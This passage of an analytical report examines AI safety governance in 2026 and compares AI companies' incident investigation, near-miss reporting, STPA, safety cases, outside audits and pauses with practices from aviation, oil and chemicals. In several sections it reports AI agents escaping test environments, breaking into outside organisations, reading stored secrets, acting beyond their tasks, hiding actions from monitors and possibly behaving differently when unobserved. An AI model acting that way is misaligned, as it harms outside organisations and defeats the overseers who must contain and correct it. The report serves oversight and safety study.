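OpenAI was also late in updating its framework. In 2025 it had written that it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI apparently had not published a new version by mid-November.

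### What the timing of a revision can't show

Three revisions at two companies are far too few to settle the matter, and more would not help much if researchers looked only at their dates. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each releases a major model every three months, independently of the others. The chance that any one rival released a model in the month before a given date is one in three, and the chance that at least one of the five did is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. Most revisions would therefore come within a month after a rival's release, even if the release had nothing to do with them.

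Some events belong in both categories. When a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the release increases commercial pressure and changes the actual risk.

The test also leaves out a third possible trigger, that a rule is about to become inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders, and that month it applied the safeguards at that standard's level for the first time. Two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

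None of these changes proves bad faith. Three days is a trivial delay, Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, and people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to follow it. But NASA showed the same pattern, waiving its O-ring constraint whenever the constraint would have stopped a launch. For any revision, it is useful to ask whether the company would have made it if the rule had not been due to apply for another year. Researchers could also ask people who don't know the dates or the company to rate each change as stricter or looser, so that their opinion of the company doesn't influence the ratings.

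### What former employees say

According to Barkett and colleagues, several accounts by people who left AI companies describe standards slipping as release after release caused no visible trouble. The three former employees they name all worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the next month that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to build advanced AI responsibly. William Saunders gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September.

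These accounts matter because they come from people who saw the decisions being made, and because they date from before any major accident. Much of the testimony about Challenger and Macondo came afterwards, when the outcome was known. But people who resign in protest are not representative of a company's staff. Former colleagues may also have influenced one another, so three similar accounts from one company are not independent evidence. A survey of current staff, like the one of Transocean's crews just before the blowout, would include the people who stayed.

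The companies have set up formal channels for such concerns. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation and promises an appropriate investigation. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and has a policy against retaliation. These measures would help someone who has seen a broken rule more than someone like Leike, whose complaint was about the company's priorities.

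### Evidence that the companies are learning

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. The leading companies employ large safety teams and publish test results with their major models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported break-ins by their own agents.

The most convincing evidence against drift is that OpenAI's detection improved. Its staff took about two weeks to notice the agents' message board in May 2026. In September, a mistake in the network settings let another model onto the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review it three minutes later. This was a single incident, and OpenAI supplied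 the figures. But it was a real event that nobody had prepared for, unlike OpenAI's earlier tests of the system on recordings of the July attack.

Anthropic's nonbinding goals have also produced some results. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system at least as good as the company's outside testers at finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

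Outsiders are gaining more access to AI companies. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four organisations, including METR, will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Barkett and colleagues think evaluators should be more independent than this, and should not depend on a company's cooperation for access or on the organisations they evaluate for money.

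Openness is also no substitute for an independent check. For example, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that nine discussed their own limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie rated every paper himself, but even after allowing for chance he estimated that no more than about 28 per cent of such papers cite such a check.

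## Which safety practices from older industries work for AI?

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and argued that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports. He also thought new rules alone would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Several safety practices from older industries now exist for AI in some form, but most are voluntary, and AI companies have often left out the parts that make the practices work elsewhere.

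### Independent accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. It is independent of the airlines and of the FAA, which regulates them. Its investigators look for the probable cause, publish their findings and recommend changes, which the FAA can decline to make. The NTSB doesn't punish anyone or write regulations.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. *One year later, NTSB looks to determine cause of DC midair collision* (Skores, 2026) describes a year-long investigation that included 32 hours of testimony over three days. The Army, the FAA and the airline all took part, and the FAA admitted that its control tower had failed to warn the airliner's pilots about the helicopter. Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports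 that investigators also found thousands of earlier occasions when planes and helicopters had come too close near the same airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is good at finding the causes of fatal accidents but can't make anyone act on its findings, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that whole organisations had failed to "heed repeated recommendations".

The collision was the deadliest American airline accident in more than 16 years. That safety record fits the view that independent investigation works, but aircraft and training also improved over the decades, so nobody can say how much the board contributed.

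AI has no equivalent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in only two days on site, though they eventually got six. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output of the AI agents they relied on was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

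Senator Ed Markey has proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them (SC Media, *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

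Subpoena power is the most valuable part of Markey's bill, because the Hugging Face investigators could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. But the bill's board would investigate cybersecurity incidents, and an AI accident may not be one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The model had not broken into anything, so the board might have had no authority to investigate.

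Speed is a more serious difficulty, because a crash investigation can take a year and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release a new version in October. A report on an old model could still be useful, because much of what went wrong at OpenAI could happen again with any capable model. Agents shared a service that could reach the internet, and staff who saw the warnings did not stop the test.

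An AI board would also need a rule about preserving evidence, because companies can routinely delete old logs and model versions, whereas aircraft wreckage remains after a crash. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that regulators specify what data developers must keep.

### Confidential near-miss reporting

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to discipline them, runs the system for the FAA and removes their names from the reports. The system's legal protection for people who report honest mistakes doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

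Near-miss reporting works because near misses are much more common than accidents. Suppose a flaw in a company's test environments lets an AI agent escape once a year, and a second barrier stops another 50 attempts. Investigators who hear only about escapes may wait a year for their first case, but those who also hear about blocked attempts will have about four a month. Somebody still has to read the reports and act on them. For example, the data already included thousands of close calls near Washington before the collision there.

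The most detailed US federal guidance for AI is a set of ten voluntary practices that the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives its two main definitions. A *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. A *control near-miss* is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Companies may share reports of both with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

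The White House's Super Intelligence Force had used stronger language a week earlier, when it said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process.

The definitions leave out a likely kind of accident, in which an outsider tricks an agent, because the guidance counts what the agent does next as instructed. For example, a command hidden in a supplier's invoice could make a company's agent pay a thief, and this would not count as a control incident. The head of operations at a security company makes this objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, adding that the practices offer little help to organisations that agents break into. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse,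 malfunctions and other unintended actions, which may fill part of the gap.

Some laws require developers to report incidents, but they did not cover much of what mattered in 2026. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The второй change matters because the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Claude attacked all began in tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's and the EU's requirements, covers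 its released models but only some of the risks from internal use.

A reporting deadline also achieves little if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect it. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. All three figures come from TechRadar. A law could start the deadline at detection, but it would also need to require monitoring that makes detection likely.

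Companies have an obvious reason to stay quiet because a candid report can help someone sue them. Hoefer notes that such a report may show what engineers knew and when. The risk is real, since California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to a company that reports early and honestly. This seems reasonable for near misses, which usually leave no victim to compensate. It is harder to justify for a break-in, and the equivalent protection in aviation doesn't cover accidents.

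Aviation's system also takes reports from individuals, whereas the federal practices for AI mainly cover reports from companies. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The researchers warned that the decision could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way their former colleagues may become more cautious about raising concerns. Markey's bill would let individuals as well as organisations report near misses anonymously, but only those involving cybersecurity.

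### Hazard analysis with STPA

STPA is a method for finding hazards in the way people and machines control a system. Dobbe applies STPA's underlying theory to a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. The system used illegitimate data and had no safeguards or model of what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe's diagnosis is persuasive, but it started from a known failure, as did Rose's study of the 737 MAX.

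The method is easier to judge when applied to a decision that AI companies make regularly. Suppose a manager must approve a test of how well the company's agents can hack. The loss to avoid is damage to an outside organisation, and the hazard is that agents instructed to attack can reach real computers. The manager is the controller, and relies on a contractor's description of the test environment and on alerts from earlier runs.

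One unsafe control action is that the manager permits the test to start while the agents can reach the live internet. A careful manager might do this for several reasons, and each one suggests a requirement:

- The contractor says the connection is closed, and the manager has no way to check. Just before each run, somebody who doesn't work for the contractor should try to reach an outside website from inside the environment. If this succeeds, the run should not start.
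- The agents have no direct connection, but a shared service can fetch files from the internet for them. The company should list every service the agents can use, and remove any that can reach outside.
- The environment was sealed when the manager checked it, but an engineer has changed it since. Permission should lapse after any change.
- An earlier run set off an alarm, but the staff who dealt with it didn't tell the manager. An unexplained alarm should block the next run.
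- The test is late, and everyone treats the permission as a formality. The person who gives it should not be responsible for the schedule.

Analysts would then do the same for the agent, which is also a controller with a process model. Anyone who tells an agent that it is in a simulation should first check that this is true.

Hindsight made this list easy to write. The first scenario matches Anthropic's accidents, and the second and fourth match OpenAI's. Still, a team could have written every item before July 2026 without knowing how the models would behave, and the check in the first item would take minutes.

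The federal practices contain some of the same ideas. They recommend a strict list of permitted network connections, all routed through a monitored gateway, and decoys called "canaries" that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. For training, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, goes further and says the responsible approach is to give frontier models no live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Leveson recommends removing hazards, and cutting the connection does that, but an agent that books travel or answers customers needs a connection to work.

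A capable agent may find a route that nobody listed. The blogger thezvi has a similar worry about safety documents that list risks, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. STPA partly avoids this problem because it starts with a constraint, such as "no agent under test reaches an outside computer", which also forbids routes nobody has imagined. But the company still has to enforce the constraint, and in September another OpenAI model got online during training.

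### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases, as Britain's offshore operators do, to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as covering use "in a given context". An oil platform has one context, but a general-purpose model may write software in one office and pay invoices in another, so a single case can't cover everything its users do with it.

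OpenAI has started with the narrower question of whether to continue training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

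*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's guidelines test the argument that a training run is safe. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

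The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI said it also required safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before release.

The hardest claim to support in these documents is that a model behaves the same when nobody is watching. Developers can't test this directly, because any test involves watching the model, so they have to test what it does when it *believes* nobody is watching.

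Ordinary test results are much weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous action, the rate of such actions is probably below about three in 10,000. But if it recognised 95 per cent of them as tests, only the other 500 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Those 500 clean runs can only put the rate below about six in 1,000, which is 20 times as high. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for developers to track how often models notice that they are being tested, and to set a level at which this blocks further progress.

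Navaie goes further and overstates the problem by writing that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. An honest model and one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly would both pass, so we can't use a pass to tell them apart. A pass does count against a third possibility, that the model misbehaves openly.

Other evidence has to separate the honest model from the deceptive one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine four claims at OpenAI, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

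1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it to try.
3. It has not tried during internal use.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, the developers would be able to detect the reasoning.

The third claim is the most useful against a model that can spot tests, because internal use is real work and gives the model less reason to suspect a test. But it depends on the fourth claim, since a developer who can't detect subversion won't find any. The fourth may fail if a model stops writing down its real reasons. OpenAI tries to prevent this by hiding the model's written reasoning from the programs that grade the model, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI also runs programs that check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. These methods fail for partly different reasons, so they provide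 better evidence together than any one does alone, but none directly shows what a model would do unobserved.

A good safety case should depend as little as possible on the claim that the model will behave well, because that claim has the weakest evidence. During training, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring, which are meant to work even if the model misbehaves. It says the model's good behaviour becomes more important once the model has wider access. The safety case would then depend more on this claim at the stage when a mistake could do more harm.

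Kroll and colleagues describe auditing and documenting models as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk, and the Nimrod aircraft's safety case supports their view. OpenAI's sensible response is to give somebody the job of trying to prove its safety argument wrong, but that person and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could define what counts as adequate evidence, though it would still belong to the industry.

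### Outside audit and the power to stop work

Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company computers and much the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

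Bank examiners work for the government and aren't chosen by the bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a second objection, from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

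A review by just two outside researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI reported fixing the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The review is good evidence that outsiders find flaws a company has missed, though it can't show how many flaws the evaluators missed.

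OpenAI's newer arrangements are more limited than Anthropic's. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
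| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, the kind of check that is a bank examiner's main job. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it supports the company's commitments under the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. The accord includes independent assessment of safety controls, but it is voluntary.

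An auditor who finds a danger also needs someone with the power to act on it. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to delay or halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want companies to answer every safety objection in writing. OpenAI's veto and dissent come close to this for training runs, although two of the three people with a veto may be under pressure to finish the run.

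OpenAI has also made it easier to stop work that is already under way. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The published terms don't give any outside evaluator the power to stop anything.

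### What each practice might have changed in 2026

| Practice | Binding on AI companies? | Who checks | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | No, only proposed in bills | Investigators whom the company invites | A board with subpoena power could have examined OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June, which its invited investigators were not asked to cover |
| Near-miss reporting | Partly: some laws cover serious incidents, but the federal practices are voluntary | State, federal and EU authorities receive reports, but may not know what is missing | A report of OpenAI's alarm on 27 June would have reached outsiders two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in |
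| STPA | No | The company itself | A connection check before each run would probably have prevented Claude's three break-ins |
| Safety case | No, OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI's senior staff, with access for auditors | The alarm on 27 June would have disproved the claim that OpenAI's agents were isolated, and paused the work if the policy had also covered tests |
| Outside audit and power to stop | No, voluntary agreements and company rules | Evaluators whom the company chooses, and its own staff | The 30-minute rule could have saved about five hours on 19 July, when agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets |

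## When should a dangerous technology be slowed, limited or given up?

Charles Perrow thought society should give up some technologies. If serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, as he argued, then someone has to decide whether each system is worth having. In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, he weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of getting the same benefits another way.

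| Policy | Perrow's reason | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | The risks outweigh any reasonable benefit | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | People can hardly do without it, or stand to gain a great deal, but are running too much risk | Some marine transport, genetic engineering |
| Tolerate and improve | It already corrects its faults to some extent, and modest efforts would help further | Chemical plants, airlines, mining, fossil-fuel power stations, cars |

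Perrow put chemical plants and nuclear plants in the same, most dangerous corner of his other chart, but here he treats them in opposite ways. He thought a nuclear accident could do far more harm, and that replacing nuclear power would cost less than replacing the chemical industry. After Fukushima, he still held that some systems were "just too dangerous to exist" (abstract of *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*).

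His placement of nuclear power is the most disputed, because abandoning it also kills people. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The World Health Organization has estimated that radiation from Chernobyl may eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. If both figures are right, the German closures killed a comparable number of people in about four years. This comparison leaves out the land that people had to abandon around Chernobyl and the chance of a worse accident.

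Perrow's scheme can accommodate this objection, since the cost of alternatives is one of its two measures. But he was mainly weighing accidents, and a coal-fired power station does most of its damage in normal operation. The answer also changes over time, because solar and wind power are far cheaper than they were in 1984.

Perrow also weakened his own case for abandoning nuclear power when he wrote in his 2011 article that Europe's largely state-run plants appeared to be safer than privately owned, poorly regulated ones in the United States and Japan. If ownership and regulation make that much difference, a government could try changing them before closing the plants.

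### Removing the hazard

Engineers can often keep a technology and remove much of what makes it dangerous. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, summed up the idea in the 1970s: "What you don't have, can't leak." His approach, *inherently safer design*, means keeping less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a milder one, running the process at lower temperatures and pressures, or simplifying the plant so there are fewer ways to make a mistake.

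The Bhopal plant stored methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped, in large tanks until it was needed as an ingredient. A plant that uses such a gas as soon as it makes it has very little to leak. But it also loses the reserve that a full tank provides, so reducing a hazard can tighten the coupling between two stages of production.

Perrow's article shows how easily a limit on stocks of a dangerous chemical can lapse. Soon after Bhopal, government inspectors cleared Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. Nine months later a similar accident there put about 135 people in hospital. The company promised to store only as much methyl isocyanate as production required, but soon resumed storing it in bulk. Removing the tanks in 1985 would have been safer than relying on that promise. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000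 gallons of the gas. The inspectors appear not to have noticed that the plant had broken the limit. Bayer stopped making the gas there in 2011.

Keeping smaller stocks can also move risk elsewhere, for instance onto the roads if a factory needs more deliveries. Some hazards can't be removed by design. The oil under Macondo would have been at the same pressure whatever BP did, though BP could have loosened the coupling by setting the backup plug before removing the mud.

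### Deciding before the effects are known

A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee all the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

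Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to reverse and keeping alternatives available, so that a mistake doesn't leave everyone stuck. He did not conclude that people should ban every technology whose effects they can't predict. His dilemma fits slow, widespread effects such as traffic and pollution better than it fits most of the accidents in earlier sections. At Macondo, for example, everyone knew that a well could blow out, and the difficulty was getting people to act on what they knew.

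### The price of ten hours

Delay costs money, and at Macondo we can estimate how much. John Guide estimated that installing the 15 extra centralizers would have taken ten hours, which at about $1 million a day comes to roughly $417,000. The disaster cost BP about $65 billion, so the delay would have been worth the money if it had cut the chance of a blowout by more than about six in a million.

Both inputs are rough. BP paid Transocean a little over $500,000 a day for the rig, and the other contractors, boats and supplies roughly doubled that. The $65 billion is BP's total from 2018. It includes fines, which are not a loss to society, and leaves out other companies' costs and uncompensated harm. But the conclusion hardly depends on either figure. If the disaster had cost only $20 billion, the threshold would still be about 21 in a million.

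Guide, at BP, feared that the extra centralizers would themselves cause trouble. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, he complained that they would add 45 pieces that could come off, and Brett Cocales agreed that he was "right on the risk/reward equation". Guide later called losing fluid into cracked rock "the No. 1 risk". The engineers seem to have thought of a poor cement job as something to repair, and they did not consider a blowout in their comparison.

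Guide's objection is a good one, because the calculation shows only how large the benefit must be to justify the expense, and more centralizers of the wrong type might have brought none. But BP could have waited for the type it trusted. Waiting three days would have cost about $3 million, and would have paid for itself if it cut the chance of a blowout by at least 46 in a million.

### The deepwater moratorium of 2010

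On 28 May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked the order on 22 June. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a revised order on 12 July and lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early.

Salazar wanted time to find out whether companies could drill safely, contain a blowout, and clean up another spill while the Macondo spill was tying up most of the available equipment. During the suspension, BP sealed its well, the department held public hearings and wrote new safety rules, and four large oil companies agreed to build a system for capping deepwater wells. Drilling resumed slowly, and the department took until the end of February 2011 to issue the first new permit for the type of well it had suspended.

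The government estimated that the ban had temporarily reduced employment on the Gulf coast by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Several of the engineers who had reviewed the department's safety report objected that they had never endorsed a blanket ban and thought it would not measurably reduce the risk.

Most of the possible benefit of the ban on drilling in the Gulf after the Macondo blowout came from what people did with the time. If the Gulf could expect one such blowout every 30 years, four and a half months without drilling would avoid about a 1.25 per cent chance of one, worth about $800 million if a blowout costs $65 billion. If the new rules cut the risk by only a tenth over the next ten years, that would be worth another $2.2 billion. The rules might have come without a ban, but companies have more reason to accept new rules quickly when they can't drill until they do.

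### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, without any government ordering them to.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the training, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training | Several weeks |
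| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused some AI training in August after the break-in at Hugging Face. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said another reason for urgency was to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

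The September pause is the best evidence that stopping can be useful. After that month's escape onto the internet, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

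OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Eleven days was long enough to find weaknesses in an environment where the company had been training its strongest models, but not to establish how much had already gone wrong. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

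Anthropic moved the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January, although no accident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens who have already moved. Smaller research projects continue, and the company may extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

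Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The figure comes from his group's own model, which he thinks slightly underestimates the delay. He also wants a much longer pause than Anthropic does. But his reasoning applies to any partial pause, since a company that keeps doing research can recover some of the time later. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, so the delay to AI progress is not the only measure of success.

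Outsiders can't check much of this. The sceptical blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the decision to investors in a legal filing. The 2010 moratorium was much easier to verify because drilling rigs are easy to see.

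### Should the whole industry slow down?

A company that pauses alone bears the full cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a delay costs an AI company $1 billion in lost business and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 500. On average, that saves the world $2 billion. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 billion of damage, the delay saves it only $200 million on average, so it has a financial reason to carry on. If its rivals had to wait too, it would lose less business by waiting.

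In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made a similar argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one version of which had 1,171 employee signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

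In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Amodei worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace among democracies, and then seeking an agreement with countries such as China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

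Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, but the companies were far larger and competing much harder. This is Collingridge's dilemma in practice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

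Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can choose to wait, but it is not evidence that every company will.

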